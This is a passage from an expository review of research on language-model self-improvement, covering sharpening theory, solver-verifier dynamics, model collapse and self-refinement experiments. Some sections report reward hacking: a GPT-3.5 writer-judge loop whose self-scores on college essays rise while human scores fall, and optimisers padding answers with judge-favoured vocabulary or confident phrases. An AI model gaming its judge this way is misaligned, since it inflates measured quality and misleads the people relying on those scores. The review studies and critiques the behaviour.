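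Such a test measures the judge on answers that have not yet been optimised to score well with it, whereas training optimises answers for exactly that. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a confident phrase that adds nothing, and the judge prefers an answer with the phrase to one without it 90 percent of the time. A test on a thousand answers would contain about one example, which would have a negligible effect on measured accuracy. Now suppose that each training round keeps the answer the judge prefers from each random pair, and that the next model reproduces the chosen answers exactly. The share of answers with the phrase grows by nearly 80 percent a round at first. It reaches about 2 percent after five rounds and 30 percent after ten, even though the judge has not changed.

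## What theory says repeated rounds can achieve

Measuring a judge describes only one round. To work out where many rounds lead, theorists replace the language model with something simple enough to analyse and assume a particular reward or rule for how it changes from round to round. The results depend heavily on those assumptions.

Any theory of self-improvement has to explain why models trained on their own judgments sometimes improve, which seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. This basic theorem of information theory states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If a model's answers depend on the world only through its parameters, nothing computed from those answers can contain more information about the world than the parameters do.

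### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute such gains to computation. A model's parameters may already determine a good answer that the model rarely produces, just as a Sudoku's printed digits determine its solution before anyone has worked it out.

A language model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer, since it only has to go through the answer token by token. Finding the most likely answer among all possible ones is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently every time. The usual shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the most likely token at each step and can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with "A" 55 percent of the time and with "B" 45 percent. After "A" there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 5.5 percent. After "B", one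 continuation has a probability of 90 percent, so that complete answer has a probability of 40.5 percent. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and ends with a 5.5 percent answer. Ten random samples would include the 40.5 percent answer more than 99 percent of the time, and comparing the samples' probabilities would then identify it.

Sharpening trains the model so that this search is no longer needed. The model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, the one with the highest self-reward is kept, and supervised fine-tuning makes the kept answers more probable. The self-reward can be any score computed from the model itself, including its verdict when prompted to judge an answer, but the theorems cover the simplest case, $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training. If the most likely answer has a probability of 5 percent, 50 samples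 will include it 92 percent of the time. A successfully sharpened model produces it in one attempt. Computer scientists call this amortisation, because the search is done once, during training, instead of every time the model is used.

Huang, Block and colleagues count a model as sharpened on a prompt if it gives the base model's most likely answer $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If a model gives an answer a probability above one half, each of the answer's tokens also has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding will find the answer.

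How many samples this takes depends on how often the base model already produces its most likely answer. The coverage coefficient measures this as an average over prompts:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

A probability of 5 percent on every prompt gives a coefficient of 20. In the worst case, any method that samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as $C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi| / \epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which it may fail. Sharpening by supervised fine-tuning comes close to this limit, so no other method of this kind could need far fewer samples in the worst case.

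The coefficient can be enormous for long answers. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 90 percent, a 100-token answer made of those tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. The paper also proves a version for training towards answers that are nearly as likely as the best one, which requires much less coverage. A reinforcement-learning variant can avoid the dependence on coverage by exploring answers the base model seldom gives. The proof for this variant assumes that the model class has a suitable structure, and its main worked example is a linear model far simpler than a real language model.

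None of these theorems is about whether answers are correct, and sharpening can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose that on every question a model gives its favourite answer 60 percent of the time and one alternative 40 percent, and that one of the two is right. If the favourite is right on 70 percent of the questions, random sampling is right $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54$ percent of the time, and complete sharpening raises this to 70 percent. If the favourite is right on only 30 percent of the questions, complete sharpening lowers accuracy from 46 to 30 percent. The limit in both cases is the accuracy of the model's favourite answers, however many rounds the loop runs. With one-word answers, greedy decoding reaches the same limit without any training, so a fair test should require sharpening to beat greedy decoding as well as random sampling.

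Huang, Block and colleagues ran that comparison with seven models on six datasets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most likely one. This beat a single random sample for every pairing of model and dataset. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, but did so for at least one model on each dataset. Correct answers also tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones in every pairing they examined, which sharpening requires.

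Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. Some base models were too poor at the task for their probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, the most likely answers were short, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability, and they skipped the written reasoning that would have led to the right result. This happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Prompted judges, by contrast, often favour longer answers. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, or taking a majority vote on the final answer, generally gave larger gains than using raw probability.

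Training captured some of the benefit. Compared with the original model's greedy answers, accuracy for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19.2 percent on the MATH dataset of harder problems, 12.5 percent on logic questions and 1.8 percent on GSM8K. For Mistral-7B, it rose by 8.9 percent on MATH, with a margin of 5.6. These are favourable cases, because the researchers picked pairings that had looked promising before training and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

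The choice of self-reward may matter less than the variety of methods suggests. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own outputs rather than an outside check. It concludes that these rewards, despite their different designs, drive the model towards a sharpened version of its initial distribution. This sharpening reinforces correct answers where the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness, and reinforces errors where it does not.

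### The gap between solver and verifier

The sharpening theorems concern a single phase of training. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole course of a loop with two quantities. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of a single sampled answer. The verifier's uncertainty $U_v$ is the same average for answers the model has selected. To select an answer, the model writes several, discards those it scores poorly and keeps the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The paper treats lower uncertainty as higher capability.

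Borrowing the idea of potential energy from physics, they assume that the gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both quantities down:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b.$$

Here $t$ counts passes of training, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and the last expression is a straight-line approximation to an unknown increasing function of the gap. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $dG/dt = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b)$, an equation for exponential decay. With $G_0$ as the starting gap and $g = G_0 - b/k$, the solution is

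$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + g\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad U_s(t) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha g}{\alpha-\beta}\Big(1 - e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}\Big).$$

Progress is fastest at the start and fades as the gap shrinks. The gap need not close completely, since it settles at $b/k$.

The formula for $U_s$ implies that, within this model, the loop gets past its initial verifier only if the verifier improves along the way. Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, with $b = 0$. If the verifier stays fixed ($\beta = 0$), the solver ends at 0.6, where the verifier began. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 0.2.

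Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training. For Phi-4-mini on MATH and GSM8K, the curves accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in uncertainty ($R^2 > 0.9$). This supports the theory less than the high $R^2$ suggests, because training minimises the verifier's uncertainty directly, so a decline is almost guaranteed, and many levelling-off curves fit ten points on a smooth decline well. The plateau follows from the assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier ($\alpha > \beta$). Fitting the first few epochs and predicting the rest would be a stronger test of the theory, and the paper recommends doing this to decide how long to train.

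The theory also needs a link between uncertainty and correctness. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in these experiments, but the equations would equally well describe a language model growing more confident in its mistakes.

A comparison of one-billion-parameter models at different training stages fits the idea of a limited reserve. The fitted solver rate $\alpha$ was 146 for a model that had only been through pretraining and basic fine-tuning, and 16 for one that had also been through further mathematical training and reinforcement learning. Developers who apply self-enhancement to a finished model may therefore gain little.

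To test the effect of a little outside data, the researchers replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model that scored 60.5 percent on MATH and 91.2 percent on GSM8K. The table shows percent accuracy on the training questions. The last column averages results from three schedules, which introduced the outside answers in the first epoch, evenly across epochs, or in the eighth epoch.

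| Model and task | Before training | Own feedback only | With some outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1 | 88.7 | 87.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the models' own feedback. The outside answers helped on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead, but made little difference or slightly hurt results on GSM8K, where the self-trained models had almost caught up with it. Because the loop never used the answer key, accuracy on the training questions is meaningful, but it does not show how well the gains carry over to new questions.

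The theory predicts that only the total amount of outside data matters, not when it arrives. In three of the four rows, the schedules differed by about one point or less. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, using the outside data early gave 53.5 percent and using it late gave 51.3 percent. That difference is about two-thirds as large as the average benefit of the outside data, so the prediction holds only roughly.

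### A guarantee of confidence

Neither theory proves that repeated rounds converge when the reward changes with the model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* sets out to do this for the stripped-down loop described earlier, in which each model's log-probabilities serve as the reward for training the next. Its central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right], \qquad y_t^*(x) = \arg\max_y \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

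This is the same coverage coefficient, recomputed for the model in each round. It equals 1 for a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and about $M$ for a model that spreads its probability almost evenly over $M$ answers. A few very uncertain prompts can dominate it. If the top answer has a probability of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, the condition number is about 51.

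The first theorem limits what one round can do. The paper counts a round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. With $n$ training samples, there are hard cases in which every self-rewarding method fails at a rate of at least

$$\Pr_x\Big[\pi_1(y_1^*(x) \mid x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\Big] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

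where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A model that starts out very unsure needs a correspondingly large sample, and if $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$, a single round can't be relied on.

The second theorem concerns $T$ rounds. Again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it states that with probability at least $1-\rho$, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

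$$\frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\, s^{-(T-1)/2}, \qquad s = 1 + (nc)^{1/2}.$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ measures the margin between the top answer and the runner-up. The error falls with the square root of the sample size. The second term of $B_T$, which depends on the quality of the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

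The proof treats the loop as a contraction, a process that moves its state closer to a fixed point at every step. It bounds the condition number by a constant plus terms that grow more slowly than the condition number itself, so large values cannot sustain themselves. The result is

$$\kappa_T \le U + q^T(\kappa_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}},$$

with $U$ as the fixed point. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, $q$ is 1/11. If $\kappa_0$ is 64 and $U$ is 2, the bound drops to 7.6 after one round and 2.5 after two. The paper takes this as the reason why iteration rescues a poor starting model, and it points to the early gains and later plateau in experiments such as those of Yuan and colleagues.

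The definition of $c$ weakens that reading. Since the minimum runs over all rounds, including round zero, every top answer of the starting model has a probability of at least $c$, and so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The term meant to capture a bad start is therefore never larger than the other term, which stays constant, so more rounds can at most halve the bound. In the numerical example, the constant term is 10 and the other falls from 8 in the first round to 2.4 and 0.7 in the next two, so $B_T$ goes from 18 to 12.4 and 10.7. Taking the minimum only over later rounds would avoid the problem, but the theorem would then assume the confidence that the early rounds are supposed to produce.

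The theorem also requires a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous model, with $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ or less. For $n = 10{,}000$, that suggests $\beta$ near 0.01. An exact update would then raise each probability to roughly the 101st power before rescaling, so one round would turn a 60-40 split into near-certainty. Practical loops use the penalty partly to prevent such jumps.

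Even a flawless version of the theorem would say nothing about correctness, because the "optimal" response in it is simply the answer that the model finds most likely. Take the earlier example of a 60-40 split with $\beta = 1$, and suppose that the model's favourite answer is wrong:

| Round | Probability of the wrong answer | Condition number | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
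| Start | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

This model never fails by the paper's criterion, since its top answer starts with a probability above one half, and its condition number improves in every round. Yet the probability of the right answer falls almost to zero. The theorem guarantees confidence and internal consistency, but it guarantees quality only if we also assume that the most likely answer is usually right.

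The guarantee also covers a narrower loop than the one Yuan and colleagues ran. It applies when the model scores an answer by its probability of writing that answer, but their judge scored each answer under a prompt, and the two scores can differ. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends its analysis to linear softmax models, a simple parametric family, but leaves full Transformers, the networks behind current language models, as an open problem.

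It does claim a safeguard against model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on model-generated data. That claim is hard to reconcile with the condition number, because a model that has lost all variety and gives one fixed answer to each prompt has a condition number of 1, the best possible score.

### Model collapse and accumulated data

Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. This loss can happen even if the model has no bias. Suppose one answer in a thousand uses an unusual but valid method, and the next model learns from a thousand random samples. The chance that none of the samples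 uses the method is 37 percent. In that case, a model that reproduces the samples exactly will never use the method, and neither will its successors.

In the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, each model learned only from the output of the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the old data stay in the training set. They compared the two arrangements in linear regression, where an exact answer is possible. The real data follow $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, with $d$ input features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w^*$ from $n$ real examples. It then generates $n$ new labels, adding fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The expected error of the model after $T$ fits is

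$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\,T, \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

When new data replace old, every fit adds the same amount of error. If data accumulate instead, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total squared error therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that of a single fit.

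| Number of fits | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

(The first model's error is set to 1.) Having more data explains only part of the benefit. If each round uses a larger set of entirely new synthetic data, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

The same contrast appeared in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on children's stories. Replacing the data raised the loss on test text in each configuration, while accumulating it left the loss equal or lower. The benefit was less clear for generated images, where errors still rose slowly with accumulated data and pictures of faces lost minor details such as glasses. Avoiding collapse in this sense is a modest standard, since it only requires the error to stay bounded. *Recursive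 Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which a model trained on real data plus all the accumulated synthetic data ended up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes another remedy from the literature, which is to add fresh real data in every round.

These results may not carry over directly to self-enhancement, because the collapse experiments trained new models on unselected samples, without a judge. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effect of filtering by people for future work. A judge can remove errors that would otherwise build up, but selection also narrows the range of answers. Another of their results suggests that narrowing speeds up the damage. When new data replaced the old, the loss rose faster with low-temperature sampling, which favours likely tokens and approximates sharpening one token at a time.

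Self-enhancement also has a different target: it is supposed to change the original distribution, whereas the collapse literature counts any departure from the original data as error. Take a prompt on which the real data split 60-40 between two answers. A model that matches the split has an expected loss of 0.67. One that has sharpened the first answer to 96 percent has a loss of 1.31, nearly twice as high, although it is the more useful model if the first answer is correct. For a user who wants many different stories or ideas, the same change only makes the model worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues distinguish at least four phenomena that researchers have called model collapse, among them unbounded error and convergence on a few typical outputs. A loop can have one of these problems without having another.

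For the same reason, accumulating data has a drawback. Old data anchor the loop to its starting point, which protects variety but also preserves the weaker answers of earlier models. Human-written examples and answers that have passed an outside check anchor the loop better than old model output does, because they contain information the loop did not generate.

### Eliciting or expanding capacity

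Kim and colleagues draw the most pessimistic conclusion from this line of work. They argue that self-enhancement can only elicit and reinforce the capacity a model already has, and may even destroy some of it through collapse. Capacity here means the information, knowledge and skills a model has internalised, while capability means the expected utility of what it does. Pretraining builds capacity, and later training mainly determines how much of it shows up as capability.

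Their formal argument describes the loop as self-training that minimises the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(A_{t-1} \,\|\, A_t)$ between successive models. The divergence is smallest when $A_t$ is identical to $A_{t-1}$, so a loop that only minimised it would not improve capability. But this description leaves out selection. A loop with a judge trains towards a filtered version of the previous model's distribution, and the filtered answers can be better than the originals, as the positive generation-verification gaps measured by Song and colleagues show.

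The data-processing inequality supports their claim more firmly. When the judge is the same model, its verdicts depend on the same parameters as the answers, plus some random numbers, so selection brings in no new facts about the world. A model that has never encountered the result of a football match can't learn it by grading its own guesses.

Kim and colleagues include skills in capacity, but a model can gain skills without gaining new information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's self-play added no information, in the information-theoretic sense, to the rules. But it turned an untrained network into a strong player, because search computed consequences implicit in the rules and training stored them in the network. Search followed by training can likewise expand a language model's capacity, if capacity means what the model can do within a realistic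 number of attempts. The claim that self-enhancement cannot expand capacity is close to true by definition if capacity covers everything that unlimited computation could derive from the model's parameters.

Without such rules, a language model has only its own judgment to decide which answers are good, so more search finds answers that fit that judgment more closely, including its mistakes.

Outside checks, such as an answer key or a program's test results, add information because they can show that the model is wrong. Each right-or-wrong verdict provides up to one bit of information that the model's parameters may not contain. But a check can only reward answers that the model produces. If the right answer turns up once in a million attempts, a loop that draws 50 samples will almost never produce it.

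Repeated rounds can loosen this limit when solving easier problems prepares the model for harder ones. Suppose a problem requires two steps and the model gets each right 1 percent of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, but it solves problems that need only one of the steps about once in 100, which is often enough for it to start learning from checked answers. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it solves the two-step problem 81 percent of the time. Whether training has elicited two latent skills or created a new one is largely a matter of definition, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

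With several models, the data-processing inequality limits the group as a whole, so one model can still learn facts that only another model had. Kim and colleagues recommend combining signals from different models and from people with different backgrounds. Sun and colleagues' experiments with answers from DeepSeek-V3 are a small example. The mixed results show that a different source helps only if it has useful information that the student lacks.

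The limit on capacity also matters less for the original purpose of self-enhancement than it sounds. Kim and colleagues define superalignment as closing the gap between a model's capability and its superhuman capacity without altering the capacity, which they expect to come from larger models and more data. Under this definition, the task is only to elicit the capacity a model already has. Their other objection is therefore more serious. A judge that rewards its own preferences instead of real quality can leave the gap unchanged or widen it, whatever the model's capacity.

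## Experiments in which a model revises answers without retraining

In-context alignment leaves the model's parameters fixed, so a judgment can affect only the current answer. It takes the fewest resources to test of any form of self-enhancement. Except by luck, an answer improves only if the model can identify what is wrong with it.

### Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Self-Refine, in 2023. The same model drafts, criticises and revises an answer, with a different prompt for each step. Suppose the task is to write a sentence containing "dog", "lake", "throw" and "umbrella". The model drafts "A man throws a stick into the lake for his dog." When prompted to criticise the draft, it responds that "umbrella" is missing. Given the task, the draft and the critique, it then writes "A man with an umbrella throws a stick into the lake for his dog." Criticism and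 revision repeat until the model finds nothing more to fix or a set number of rounds is reached.

Madaan and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 5 to 40 percentage points higher with this loop than with a single answer. Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, gained up to 13 points on code generation. These models are now outdated, but the results started a dispute about where such gains come from.

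### Answer keys and weak first prompts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several reported gains to help that a model would not normally have. Some earlier experiments had used the answer key to stop the loop when the first answer was right, so revision could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers ran up to two rounds of critique and revision, with and without the key. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

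| Model and dataset | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

GPT-3.5 needed almost no skill at revision to achieve its gain on CommonSenseQA when the answer key showed which of its answers were wrong. Each question has five options, so picking a remaining option at random after each wrong answer would have corrected half of the missed questions within two tries, for an accuracy of 87.9 percent. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent.

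Unaided revision sometimes worked. In one GSM8K problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. When asked to find problems, it called a true statement from the question a mistake but still arrived at the right answer, $24. Over the whole dataset, though, GPT-3.5 turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Milder wording made accuracy fall less. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5 to 91.0 percent.

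Some apparent gains from revision also came from a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task is to write text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly state that every concept had to appear, and this became clear only at the feedback stage. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that, with the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8 percent in its first answer, and revision lowered this to 75.1 percent.

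### Why strong models lose more easily

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates two rates that the change in accuracy combines. Let $q$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-q)R - qH.$$

Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters corrected 35.0 percent of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 19.1 percent of its correct ones. Because it started at 17.4 percent accuracy, it gained 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates that started at 80 percent would lose about 8 points. Gains and losses cancel at an accuracy of $q = R/(R+H)$, where $R$ is the share of wrong answers corrected and $H$ the share of correct answers spoiled. Here $q$ is about 65 percent, and further rounds at the same rates would move accuracy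 towards that level from above or below. GPT-4, at 95.5 percent, would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones to avoid losing accuracy.

Llama's first-pass accuracy of 17.4 percent is very low for grade-school mathematics, even for a small model, so some of the gain may come from a poor first pass, as it did with Self-Refine's prompt.

### Scores that rise when the essays do not improve

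Huang, Chen and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. They thought self-correction might still help with style or safety, because a model can recognise an inappropriate response more reliably than it can spot a faulty argument. Essay editing is a natural test of this idea, because nearly any essay can be improved.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both writer and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and gave comments, and the writer revised the essay. The researchers also hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three annotators scored each essay on the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

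When GPT-3.5 both revised the answers and judged them, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and the human scores fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, in which optimisation raises a measure of quality without raising quality. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

The gap between the judge and humans depended on how much of the conversation the writer and judge had in common. When GPT-3.5 saw the same number of earlier rounds in both roles, the gap was clear, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Length alone can't explain this, because the unequal settings contained more text than the setting in which both roles saw one round. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history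 leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

They also gave the essays to a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This copy had the same parameters, so self-preference alone does not explain the inflation. A developer can remove much of the problem by giving the judge only the text it has to judge. However, with only 23 essays per setting, a small gap in the unequal settings may have gone undetected.

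Separate contexts don't stop a loop from adapting to a judge's preferences. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on loops that change prompts instead of weights, the optimiser raised its score by filling the answers with vocabulary the judge favoured.

The essay scores also show that a simple division between style and reasoning is inadequate. GPT-3.5's judge and the human annotators agreed on steady improvement only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and personal style, human scores levelled off after one round or fell. A missing comma, like a missing word in the Self-Refine example, is easy to see and fix, whereas a request for "more vivid" writing gives the model much less guidance. Instructions that can be checked point by point are also good candidates for critique because omissions are easy to identify and correct, especially if the first attempt overlooked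 one.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, often including phrases such as "wait" and checks of earlier steps. Such checking might also help them revise a finished answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, many of them reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from mathematics, law, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every one. The models had up to five turns.

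Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5 to 31.3 percent, GPT-5 from 27.5 to 29.1, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7 to 20.8. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1 to 7.9, and its reasoning became 69.7 percent shorter after the first turn. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent when the researchers told it which criteria it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent even when it received only the full checklist, with no indication of which items its answer had missed.

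Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can make corrections but often can't find what to correct. That seems mostly right, although the checklists exaggerate the contrast. For most problems, the researchers derived the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of the solution.

Results differed by field. In law, tested with essay questions from the California bar exam, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. In science and mathematics, most models' scores changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. The law results depend on an AI grader, and the essay experiment shows why human scores would be a useful check.

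*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results, using some tasks chosen because their answers are easy to check. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires going through the formula. On this task, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Mistral Large from 34.6 to 65.0. The other tests included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Across the BBEH subtasks, gains were larger where other models had rated the answers as easier to verify.

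One can estimate how informative the revisions in these experiments are by taking the cases in which exactly one of the draft and the revision is correct and counting how often it is the revision. If the second pass were only a fresh, independent answer to the same prompt, the revision would be the correct one in 50 percent of these cases, since a change from right to wrong would be as likely as a change from wrong to right. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions. The counts for GSM8K and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, come from Zhang, and the rest come from Stav and colleagues.

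| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Revision is the correct one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5 | 2.1 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | 28.9 | 3.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH, open answers | 14.1 | 2.4 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE, multiple choice | 10.6 | 9.3 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH, multiple choice | 12.8 | 13.3 | 49 |
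| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 2.0 | 2.4 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, BoolQ | 3.7 | 4.9 | 43 |

On SAT, the revised answer is nearly always better than the original. In the bottom half of the table, it is better about half the time. The Phi figure is based on only 58 changed answers, and a length limit cut off about half of that model's first reasoning traces. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang tested, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

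So since 2023, models have become better at correcting their own answers without help on problems where answers are easy to check, but have improved much less on other problems. Most of these tests used small models or models from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

### The price of another look

In experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues, one round of revision took three model calls and two rounds took five. Those calls could instead have produced independent answers for a majority vote. A vote over three answers per question raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7 to 82.5 percent.

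*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) also found that independent attempts outperformed sequential ones, in which the model is given its earlier solutions. Both approaches produced the same number of solutions to competition mathematics and programming problems. Models that were given their earlier solutions reasoned less and explored less, and some repeated a program word for word after it had failed a test. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did no comparable harm, so a long context was probably not the cause. In mathematics, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

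*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite, that sequential refinement beats parallel voting when both use the same amount of computation. The results may differ partly because of how computation was counted. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, but their revised solutions used fewer thinking tokens than independent ones, so the parallel method used more computation.

Reasoning models also revise within a single response. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percent. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection helped every model on an open-ended task, but 85 percent of the new attempts repeated the original type of failure. Reasoning models had no advantage on this task.

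The strongest results come from systems that use a lot of computation to check their answers. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof, improve it, list its errors and gaps, and revise it, without an answer key, web search or code. The pipeline accepted a proof only if it passed five checks in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in every role, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and chose one, scores ranged from 21 to 38 percent.

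Repeated checks make sense if errors vary from one reading to the next. If the readings are independent, a check that misses a particular flaw 30 percent of the time would miss it five times in a row in only 0.2 percent of cases. However, a sound proof with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm at each reading would pass all five only 59 percent of the time.

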